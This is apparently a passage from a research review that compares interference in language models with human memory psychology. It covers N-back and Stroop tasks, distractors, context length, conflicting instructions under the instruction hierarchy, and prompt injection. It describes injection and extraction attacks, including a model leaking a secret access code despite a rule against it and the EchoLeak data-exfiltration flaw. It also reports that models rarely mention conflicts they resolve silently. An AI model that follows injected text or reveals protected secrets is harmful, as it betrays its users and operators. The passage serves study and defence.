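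*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models with up to 141 billion parameters on 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human data. In the 2-back task, people answered "match" 37 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, while the gap for models was only 5 points. Only the three models that reasoned before answering beat people on this measure.

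Models in *CogBattery* also answered "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7% for people and 4% for Gong's models. Gong set a separate threshold for each model, which corrects for a general tendency to answer "match", whereas Hou and colleagues scored the answers as given. These scoring methods probably explain much of the difference between the two sets of models.

Work with digits also suggests that models have more trouble using items than keeping them. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated digits in order almost perfectly but did very badly at reversing them.

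### When a familiar response competes

Competition can also come from training rather than from an earlier item in the input. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. Reading is a habit so automatic that it interferes with naming the colour.

*CogBattery* replaces the ink with a written colour label. Models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and label agreed to 55.5% when they disagreed. People's accuracy in the original ink task fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text version, so some of the gap may come from the change of format.

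The effect was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. Across all models, conflict lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it did in people. For the large models, this excess was 4.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The large models gave the word itself 8.9 points more often than people did, compared with 33 points more often across all models.

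Longer lists can bring the problem back. Patel, Wang and Fan showed models images with up to 40 coloured words. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the conflicting colours correctly with five words and 15% with 40, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had similar difficulties. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports 1% for GPT-4o at 40 words, though both accounts describe a collapse. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the coloured items were strings of X's, so the problem wasn't naming colours. Patel told Dolan that models that ran code to solve the task tended to get everything right, and that more training data could probably make models reliable on longer lists.

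The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) first asked models "What color is the word in this image?", which could also mean the colour that the word names. With more explicit instructions, one model identified the ink colour correctly 31% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. Some apparent failures of control may therefore be misunderstandings of the instruction.

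### Words with a temporary meaning

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task to definitions. A prompt says that "doctor" means "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning favours "hospital". In the control prompt, a neutral word such as "class" means "forest". Wang measures interference as the drop in the model's preference for "forest" over "hospital" from the control prompt to the "doctor" prompt.

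In one example, a small Gemma model gave "forest" odds of about 19 million to 1 over "hospital" in the control prompt and about 3,000 to 1 with "doctor". The old meaning greatly reduced the odds, but "forest" remained far more likely. Wang's measure can therefore detect interference even when the model would answer correctly.

All 11 models showed interference on average, which reduced the odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Interference was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It was greater when the familiar word was more strongly linked to the wrong answer, except when the definition swapped a word for its opposite, such as "small" for "big".

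Wang then used these opposites to try to undo the interference in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying internal activity from the control prompt at three places (the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question) restored almost all of the lost preference. When the activity for the new meaning came from a different item, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the right answer lost even more support, so this didn't restore the preference. But the replacement items usually had different right answers, so the test can't show whether the model needed the link between word and meaning or just the identity of the right answer.

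### From letters to instructions

A model could attend strongly to a system prompt that requires English, and a probe might be able to detect the rule in the model's activity, while twenty earlier replies in French still lead it to reply in French. If so, removing the French replies should help more than making the rule more prominent. This would also explain how a model can restate a rule while breaking it.

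Extending this result from letters to instructions is an inference. In the N-back task, only position distinguishes the target from a lure. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, so instructions may have a protection that letters lack. The Stroop tasks and Wang's definitions are closer to real instructions, and larger models did better on both.

A direct test would be to probe for the English rule while the model is replying in French. If the probe finds the rule, the next step would be to suppress the content of the French replies and see whether the model returns to English.

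## Irrelevant material and sheer length

In the update lists and letter sequences, the items that competed with the target were of the same kind as the target. Most of a long input, such as a contract or a day's chat, is unlike the target, and much of it is irrelevant to the current question. Adding more of this text makes the input longer, increases the amount of irrelevant material, and makes it more likely that some of that material resembles the target. Researchers have tried to vary each of these factors alone, with mixed success.

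### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and made versions of each with an added sentence that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added detail is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of the altered versions. It solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems.

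The choice of problems probably exaggerates this drop. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, whereas the same model solved about 60% of an unselected set. A model that barely solves a problem may fail after any change to the wording. The evidence that the extra sentence's topic matters is more convincing, because it comes from comparing altered problems with each other. Accuracy was 63% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

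Current models still have this weakness on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Akimitsu designed the passages to look relevant, so the drop can't be attributed to irrelevance alone.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11 percentage points and models without a reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reasoning models scored higher to begin with, so they lost 17% of their correct answers, compared with 31% for the others. Only five models had no reasoning mode, too few to settle whether reasoning helps.

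### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24% lower than without filler.

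Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces. This generally did less harm, but Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list of 50 still fell by 48%. In one example, the model failed to use information it had, as in the N-back task. The prompt gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that x2 was 100, then replied that it couldn't calculate x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

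Larger models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at all lengths. On school arithmetic with 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 points and Gemini's rose by 6.

Spaces can still take up attention, so Du and colleagues masked the filler. The model couldn't attend to it, and only the distance between the facts and the question remained. Llama still lost 21 points on the exam problems and 50 on the sums. Attention dilution can't explain these losses.

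*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* argues that masking is a poor test of length. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96–99% with the filler visible and 48–54% with it masked. Masking leaves a long gap between positions, which models never encounter in training, and this gap may cause the lower accuracy.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the facts, so that no gap separated the facts from the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small open model. Both models encode the distance between tokens, and the distance between the facts and the question was the same as in the short version. Attention dilution is a plausible explanation, although the start of the prompt was also further from the question. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* itself found that visible spaces lowered accuracy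 on exam questions at 4,096 tokens, though not at 2,048. Neutral filler therefore seems to do more harm when a model has to work something out than when it only has to find a fact.

Length may also change how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write less reasoning for the same problem when it comes with irrelevant context. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned the extra text only briefly, to note that it was irrelevant, and showed no sign that the text had misled the model. A model that reasons less could make more mistakes even if nothing competes with the target.

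### Similar and dissimilar distractors

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests. These were random documents, unrelated chat histories, or texts that a model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 80 without distractors, 74 with a random document, 67 with an unrelated chat history and 57 with a text resembling the question.

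Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but they average scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can dominate. With an ordinary average, the 80% drop becomes 45%. The harm also depended on the task. Similar texts lowered Gemini's score from 87 to 37 on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics.

The distractors in that study also differed in length. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, held their number constant. In psychology, extraneous load is the effort that comes from how a task is presented rather than from how hard it is. Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks:

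- word problems in arithmetic
- chains of five steps, such as "Lutu becomes Nogu", in which the model had to find the starting material
- analogies, in which the model had to infer a rule, such as adding "#" to a code, and apply it.

Each prompt mixed the target problem with others of the same type. The table gives average accuracy before and after each change.

| Change | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
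| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 problem in the prompt to 20 | 89.3% → 86.8% | 93.3% → 90.8% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| From dissimilar to similar distractors | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Counting the word "the" as a second task | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
| Shuffling the lines of all problems together | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |

Similar distractors did no harm in the chains, where the question named a material that belonged only to the target chain. This fits cue overload, since the distractors didn't match that cue. In the analogies, every distractor was a worked example of another possible rule, so even a few did a lot of harm. Evidence accumulation also predicts this result.

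Shuffling had the largest effect on word problems, although it left the length and content almost unchanged and numbered labels still showed which lines belonged together. Long, untidy prompts may therefore be difficult partly because the model has to piece the relevant parts together. Newer models differ greatly in how well they handle unusual presentation. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 changes to how competition mathematics problems were presented lowered accuracy by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

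Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models on real contracts. When the number of contract excerpts in the prompt rose from 1 to 50, the average score for overlap with the correct clause fell from 74 to 48. Adding excerpts increased both the prompt's length and the number of clauses that could compete with the correct one.

### Why a few similar passages do most of the damage

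In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. The rest was either repetitive filler or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, and much more slowly after that. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% caused 58% of the total decline.

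Softmax can produce this pattern. Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve information. On average, hard distractors scored 5.83 higher than the filler, so each of their tokens got about $e^{5.83}$, or 340, times as much weight. If p is the share of hard distractors and the input is very long, the target's attention compared with its level at p = 0 is roughly

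$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1+339p}$$

The target keeps 23% of its original attention when 1% of the distractors are hard and 3% when 10% are hard, so further distractors can reduce it only slightly more. Accuracy fell less steeply than attention, so the two aren't proportional. Sharpening attention throughout the model lowered accuracy further, and Gong's results on the N-back task were similar.

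Gao and colleagues also removed passages, shortening the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. One series began with 80% hard distractors and another with 80% random passages, and only passages of that type were removed from each. Until the input reached 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both series.

The improvement from removing random passages is strong evidence that unrelated text matters. About 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the input throughout that series, so having fewer of them can't explain the improvement. The formula predicts little benefit from the removal if random passages get as little attention as the filler, because the hard distractors would already get about 99% of the attention that goes to distractors. But Gao and colleagues measured the scores for the repetitive filler, and random Wikipedia passages may compete more strongly for attention.

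Gao and colleagues also shortened the input while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy again improved. They attribute this improvement to length alone. But shortening the input this way removed about four-fifths of the hard distractors, so cue overload predicts the same improvement.

### Many instructions at once

A long prompt may consist entirely of rules that apply. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check all 642,430 replacements. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of rules and the length of the text increased, and some answers broke down completely.

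Each word had only one rule, so this isn't cue overload in the strict sense. The result is closer to what Wang and Sun found when Llama 4 Maverick had to report many keys at once.

The shape of the decline varies between models. Kutomanov describes an earlier study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, while GPT-4o declined exponentially, fastest at the start. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500. A test with few instructions could therefore make a model like o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro look much more reliable than it would be with a long list.

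Another study in Kutomanov's review, by Eliav, found that with 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one. The models may still have followed most of the rules, because a model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time follows all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers.

A second task can also interfere with instructions. According to the same review, Mittal combined formatting rules with tasks such as arithmetic or retelling a long text, and compliance with the rules fell by 2–21%. The rules could also reduce performance on the task. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a formatting rule.

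### Cue overload or attention dilution

Adding spaces lowers accuracy and removing random passages raises it, so interference from similar items can't be the whole explanation. Attention dilution can account for both results. But similarity also matters, because replacing filler with the same amount of similar text made a large difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The effects of length and similarity both follow from softmax, as in the blood pressure example.

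*LongGuard* (2026) measured dilution directly in guardrails, models that check text for unsafe content. As more text surrounded an unsafe passage, the passage received a smaller share of attention. When the passage was repeated as the input grew, the copies together received a larger share at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. More copies would be expected to receive more attention in total, but the result shows that a long input doesn't reduce attention to a passage that makes up enough of the text.

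Unrelated text may also produce competitors by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) argues that the highest score among the wrong candidates rises with the number of candidates in the input. Suppose the scores of unrelated tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores is then about 3.2 above the mean on average, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4 above it. A target token that scores 4 above that mean would usually beat every unrelated token in the shorter input but not in the longer one.

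This would make varied text more harmful than the same number of identical spaces, because only varied text can produce an unusually high score. The models Du and colleagues tested generally did worse with essays than with spaces. But the essays' meaning could also have distracted the models, so random words would be a better test.

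## Two instructions that cannot both be followed

Kutomanov's long lists of replacement rules were hard to follow, but no rule contradicted another. A developer and a user can also give instructions that no single reply can satisfy. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on conflicts of this kind. In one, the system prompt asks for a response of at least 10 sentences, and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5.

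Under the instruction hierarchy, the correct reply is a blog post of ten or more sentences. The developer's length rule overrides the user's, but the rest of the user's request still applies, so the model should not refuse to write the post. The target is the length rule in the system prompt. If the model writes four sentences, this is retroactive interference, because the user's message came after that rule.

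### How the hierarchy works

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in 2024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, place conversation history between user messages and tool outputs. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, turn the ranking into a rule for deciding which instructions are active. If $I$ is the set of all instructions in the input and $r(i)$ is the rank of the source of instruction $i$, the active instructions are

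$$A = \{\, i \in I : \text{no } j \in I \text{ with } r(j) > r(i) \text{ conflicts with } i \,\}$$

This rule doesn't settle conflicts between instructions of equal rank, such as two messages from the same user. It also assumes that the model can tell which text is an instruction, and that may depend on the task. Suppose an email asks when a company will release its next product. The question is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes a request if the user wants the model to answer the emails. That request may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing company plans.

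Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-ranked instructions either agreed or conflicted with higher-ranked ones, so that it would learn to ignore only the conflicting ones. OpenAI's newer training set, IH-Challenge (2026), is designed for reinforcement learning. Each example has a protected instruction, a place for an attack in a later, lower-ranked message, and a grader that checks whether the attack succeeded. *Position, Role or Label?*, a review of this work by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), reports that training GPT-5 mini on IH-Challenge raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Other researchers have changed how the model reads its input, for example by adding a signal to each token that shows the rank of its source.

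A model may learn to handle the kinds of conflict it was trained on without learning the ranking itself. Geng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on four kinds of conflict and tested it on two others, where it improved inconsistently. The experiment was small and used one training method, so it doesn't show what larger training efforts can achieve.

### Results from different tests

The six models in *Control Illusion*, all from 2024, followed a rule 75–91% of the time when it was the only one given. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting rules, the models followed the system prompt's rule and not the user's in 10–46% of replies, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

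When the user's message contained both rules and gave neither priority, all six models favored writing at least ten sentences over writing fewer than five, and lower case over capitals. The blog post example is therefore easier than its reverse, in which the system prompt asks for the short version. Geng and colleagues tested every pair of rules both ways round, so these biases don't inflate the averages.

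On the tasks in *IHEval*, GPT-4o scored 92% when all the instructions were in one message without a conflict, and 70% when instructions from sources of different rank conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B also started at 92% but fell to 14%. The best open model, Qwen2 72B, scored 48% on conflicts.

More recent models do much better on some tests. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-BENCHMARK*, and overall scores ranged from 33% to 98%. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 85% of conflicts with the user, and the user's task in 70% of conflicts with text in a tool's output (covered in the next section). They followed a ban on one particular tool in about 90% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53%. Stronger wording of the system prompt, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78% to 93% on matched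 prompts.

These figures don't measure progress since 2024, because the tests count different replies as successes. *IH-BENCHMARK* can count a refusal as a success if the system prompt prohibits something. *Control Illusion* counted a reply as a success only if it followed the system prompt's rule in full, and it treated an answer in both English and French as following neither language rule.

### Separating position, role and label

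A system prompt usually comes first, has its own role marker and reads like a policy. If a model ignores it, any of these three features could be responsible. Laddha and colleagues' WhoWins test keeps the text of each instruction fixed and varies how it reaches the model.

WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five conflicting instructions, of which a model can follow only one. In one scenario, the model has to write data for a program, and the operator's policy, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note each require a different style for the field names, such as "camelCase" or "snake_case". Qwen3-8B reread the configuration tool's output and used the style given there, although tool output ranks lowest.

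Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They ran the Qwen models with and without reasoning, which made 26 configurations. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, those in which the model followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

| Instruction that the model followed | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
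| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later of two lines from the user, a tool or a memory note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line in the opening system message, against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The first two rows use the same pairs of lines, with one line in each pair from the user and one from a memory note. When both lines were in one message, models in every configuration followed the first much more often than the second. They also favored the first of two conflicting lines inside the system message, where they followed the second only 11–36% of the time.

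Qwen 3 models followed the operator's line less often than they followed an early line from the user, a tool or a memory note. The gpt-oss models usually followed the operator, which fits their training to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. The families also differ in chat format and other details, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

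The gpt-oss figures are lower when they include undecided replies. These models took no action in about a fifth of all replies, usually because they asked for missing content. Across all usable replies, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. Qwen3.5-122B, which is about as large as gpt-oss-120b, did so about 30% of the time.

### The system role and a written label

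To test the effect of the role marker, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's line first, in either the real system message or a user message. The text was identical in both, including the label "Operator policy for this deployment." or a similar one for the repository. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 26 configurations followed the line 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message.

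This is surprising, since the role marker is supposed to give the line more authority. One possible reason is that the software also puts the tool descriptions in the system or developer message. The operator's line is then next to them, whereas a line in a user message comes after them. No configuration showed a clear drop in tasks about output format, which had no task tools.

The tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because tasks about the order of steps or whether to refuse an action also came with tools, and in these tasks the developer role still raised gpt-oss's compliance by 19 to 26 points. When the operator's line came last, the two gpt-oss models also followed it more often in the developer role (88% of the time) than as labelled user text (54–63%).

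Moving the system message to the end also helped Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but only three of ten configurations followed the operator's line in a majority of conflicts. Qwen 3.5's chat format doesn't allow a late system message.

Most instructions in WhoWins are a single line, which makes them unusually prominent. For 50 tool and file scenarios, Laddha and colleagues placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. Compliance with the operator's instruction fell from 76% to 46% in gpt-oss-20b, from 85% to 70% in gpt-oss-120b, and from 47% to 15% in Qwen3.5-122B without reasoning. Some weaker models followed the operator more often in realistic text, so the single-line format doesn't bias all the results in the same direction.

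Models follow the higher-priority instruction more often when the prompt states which one has priority. In another WhoWins experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the system prompt stated that lower numbers take precedence. Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. Geng and colleagues found a similar result with older models. GPT-4o mini obeyed the higher-priority rule 43% of the time when only the message roles indicated priority, and 81% when the user's message numbered the rules and stated which took priority. Even so, no configuration in WhoWins followed the priority numbers in as many as 95% of usable replies.

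### More than two instructions

An agent can receive conflicting instructions from several sources at once. Applied to this case, the cue-overload formula predicts that the agent's chance of following an instruction is that instruction's strength divided by the total strength of all the instructions. If each instruction has a fixed strength, the results of conflicts between two instructions can be used to predict what happens with three or five.

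But results for pairs don't always determine the result for three. Suppose a model's order of preference among instructions A, B and C varies from prompt to prompt. Laddha and colleagues compare two possibilities:

| | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders of preference | A-B-C 50%, B-A-C 20%, C-B-A 30% | A-B-C 20%, B-A-C 50%, C-A-B 30% |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
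| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| A, B and C each win against both others | 50%, 20%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 30% |

The pairs are identical, but A usually wins the three-way conflict in the first case and B in the second. The fixed-strength formula predicts 41%, 41% and 18% in both cases.

Laddha and colleagues then used the pairs in WhoWins to forecast the larger conflicts. In Qwen 3, forecasts based only on the order of the instructions achieved 50–62% of the improvement over guessing that was possible from knowing both the sources and their order. In gpt-oss, they achieved only 1–27%. Giving each source its own strength improved forecasts in both gpt-oss models and most Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only three of ten Qwen 3 configurations. Also accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the task improved forecasts in every configuration.

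Which instruction a model follows depends much on the particular case. Even forecasts based on the observed results for each set of sources in each order were correct for only 44–70% of replies. A developer who tests a conflict once, with one wording, could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion.

When several sources gave the same instruction, the larger group won 66–75% of decided replies. This was close to what Laddha and colleagues predicted by adding up the chances of the individual sources. Agreement helped mostly because each additional source gave the instruction another chance to be followed, and there was little sign that the sources also reinforced one another.

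### Replies rarely mention the conflict

When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of decided replies in any configuration flagged the conflict or hedged, so users would seldom learn that the model had dropped an instruction. Laddha and colleagues searched the answers for fixed phrases but didn't search the models' reasoning, so the models may have detected more conflicts than their answers included.

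Qwen models followed the earlier instruction more often when they flagged a conflict than when they didn't (33% compared with 13% for Qwen 3, and 44% compared with 28% for Qwen 3.5). Noticing the conflict may have made them less likely to follow the latest instruction automatically, but the prompts that led to flagging may also have differed in other ways. A model can still make the wrong choice after noticing a conflict. In one reply, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five conflicting instructions, then chose the user's over the operator's because it was the most immediate and explicit.

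The older models in *Control Illusion* acknowledged the conflict in 0.1–20% of replies. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini acknowledged it, they almost never followed only the user's rule, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training. But about half of these replies satisfied neither rule.

### Primacy and recency

People who hear a list of words and then recall them in any order remember the first few and the last few best. Psychologists call these the primacy and recency effects, and they usually explain primacy by the extra rehearsal that early words get. If people do a distracting task for half a minute after the list, the recency effect largely disappears but the primacy effect remains.

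With only two instructions, one is first and the other is last, so these effects don't predict which one a model will follow. They do predict that text after both instructions will weaken the later one. In Qwen 3, the later instruction's share was 17 to 29 points lower when both instructions came before the task than when the later one followed it.

The resemblance to human recall may be superficial, since the task was only one sentence long and both instructions were still in the context window. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task reads as a correction to it. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could keep the task first and add a neutral sentence after both instructions. If the recency effect fades as it does in people, the neutral sentence should weaken the later instruction. If the model treats that instruction as a correction, the added sentence should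 make little difference.

People tend to recall the middle of a list worst, which also suggests that a model given five conflicting instructions would follow the middle ones least often. The forecasts in WhoWins can't show this pattern, because they assume that the chance of an instruction being followed rises or falls steadily from the first position to the last. Counting which instructions the model's replies followed could show whether the pattern exists.

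Conflicting instructions also differ from a list-learning experiment, which measures recall. A person who omits a word has usually failed to retrieve it, but a model has both instructions in its context and can follow only one. Their order can affect which one it follows even if the model retrieves both perfectly.

### Why a message boundary changes the winner

The one-message and two-message versions had the same words in the same order, with the task last, and differed only in the markers between messages. Attention dilution can't explain such a large effect, because the markers add very little text. Cue overload can't explain it either, because both versions had the same number of competing instructions.

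A more plausible explanation is that models have learned that a later message usually replaces an earlier one, because people often change their minds during a conversation. Two lines in the same message arrive together, so neither is an update of the other, and the model may treat the first as the main instruction. If so, beginning the second line with "actually" should make models follow it more often.

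Another possibility is that the line nearest the start of a message has an advantage. Both instructions would then have it when sent as separate messages, but only the first would when they are combined. Similarly, when pauses divide a list into groups, people show separate primacy and recency effects for each group. Starting the combined message with a neutral sentence would test this idea, because it would move the first instruction away from the marker at the start of the message.

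Following the later message is often reasonable. The user's line and the memory note both arrived in the user role, so the hierarchy didn't rank one above the other. But it is a fault when a model follows a later message over the system prompt, as Qwen 3 seems to do.

### Three ways to fail

WhoWins shows which instruction a model followed, but not how it reached that choice. Kariyappa and Suh divide failures into three types by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its reply:

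- In an *identification* failure, the reasoning leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
- In a *resolution* failure, it includes the relevant instructions but picks the wrong one.
- In a *realization* failure, it makes the right choice, but the reply doesn't follow it.

One experiment used conflicts between system and user messages from *IHEval*, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges inserted between the two messages. At each length, there were 541 conflicts about rules such as word counts and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a password. A language model classified the failures of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

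The most common type of failure varied with the model, the kind of conflict, and the length of the conversation. On the formatting rules, most of Qwen's failures were resolution failures when the two instructions were next to each other, but identification failures became the most common as the conversation grew. Gemma failed less often, but its failures also shifted towards identification. In the safety conflicts, Qwen's failures were mainly in resolution, while Claude's were mainly in realization.

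In one realization failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction not to include it in the response. The user asked for the system prompt's instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but its reply translated the instructions faithfully and revealed it. This is close to goal neglect, since the rule appeared correctly in the reasoning just before the reply broke it. It also resembles Gong's N-back results, in which a model's activity contained the right information but its answer was wrong.

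The growth in identification failures fits attention dilution, but each inserted exchange both lengthened the context and added a user request that the model had apparently fulfilled. These exchanges could have taught the model to follow whatever request came last, as the evidence accumulation account predicts. Inserting the same amount of text without any requests would separate the two explanations.

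The share of each type of failure also depends on how Kariyappa and Suh count them. Their definitions treat a missed conflict as a resolution failure, but their scoring rules count it as an identification failure, which could make identification failures look more common. They also use the model's written reasoning as evidence, while recognizing that it may be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

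Another experiment by Kariyappa and Suh shows that a model can fail to follow a rule even though it can tell, when asked, that a request conflicts with it. The system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. Gemma stayed in English 62% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When asked instead whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right at every conversation length.

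The question may have brought the English rule back, but the result shows that the rule was still accessible after eight exchanges. When Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 checked their own drafts against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrote them where necessary, violations of the formatting rules fell by 81–99%. The check increased Gemma's median response time by 48%. A larger share of the remaining failures were realization failures, in which the model had already worked out the right answer but did not give it.

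## Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

Prompt injection means putting instructions into material that a model will process, in the hope that the model will follow them. It is direct when a user types the instructions and indirect when they arrive through a document or a tool. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, where the page's author has written that AI assistants should answer in rhyme. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a more harmful case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user doing anything.

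The target here is the user's request for a summary. The page comes after the request, so any effect it has on the reply's style is retroactive interference.

Ranking the sources isn't enough to prevent this, because the page's instruction doesn't conflict with the user's, who said nothing against rhyme. The model has to treat the sentence as part of the page's content, not as an instruction.

A model can't ignore every command in a document, because some tasks, such as answering emails, involve following the instructions a document contains. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a test called AgentDyn, in which defences that looked effective against fixed attacks also interfered with helpful outside instructions.

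### How people work out where a memory came from

People make a similar judgement when they try to remember whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for it. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry with the same title that a memory doesn't usually include a label for its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to include more sights and sounds than memories of imagined ones, so people tend to take a vivid memory for something that happened. They make more mistakes when two sources are alike.

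Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested how the similarity between heard and imagined voices affected the memory of 24 students. The students heard an assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in a second assistant's voice, and the third in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. A few minutes later, in a surprise test, they had to say whether they had heard each word, imagined it or done neither.

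Students who had used their own voice named the right source for 89% of the words they recognised, compared with 78% for those who had used the second assistant's voice and 62% for those who had used the speaker's. Guessing would give about 50%. The three groups were about equally good at telling old words from new ones, so they differed mainly in how well they remembered where the words came from. Each group had only seven to nine people, but a second experiment with 15 people also found a gap between the students' own voice (75%) and the speaker's (64%).

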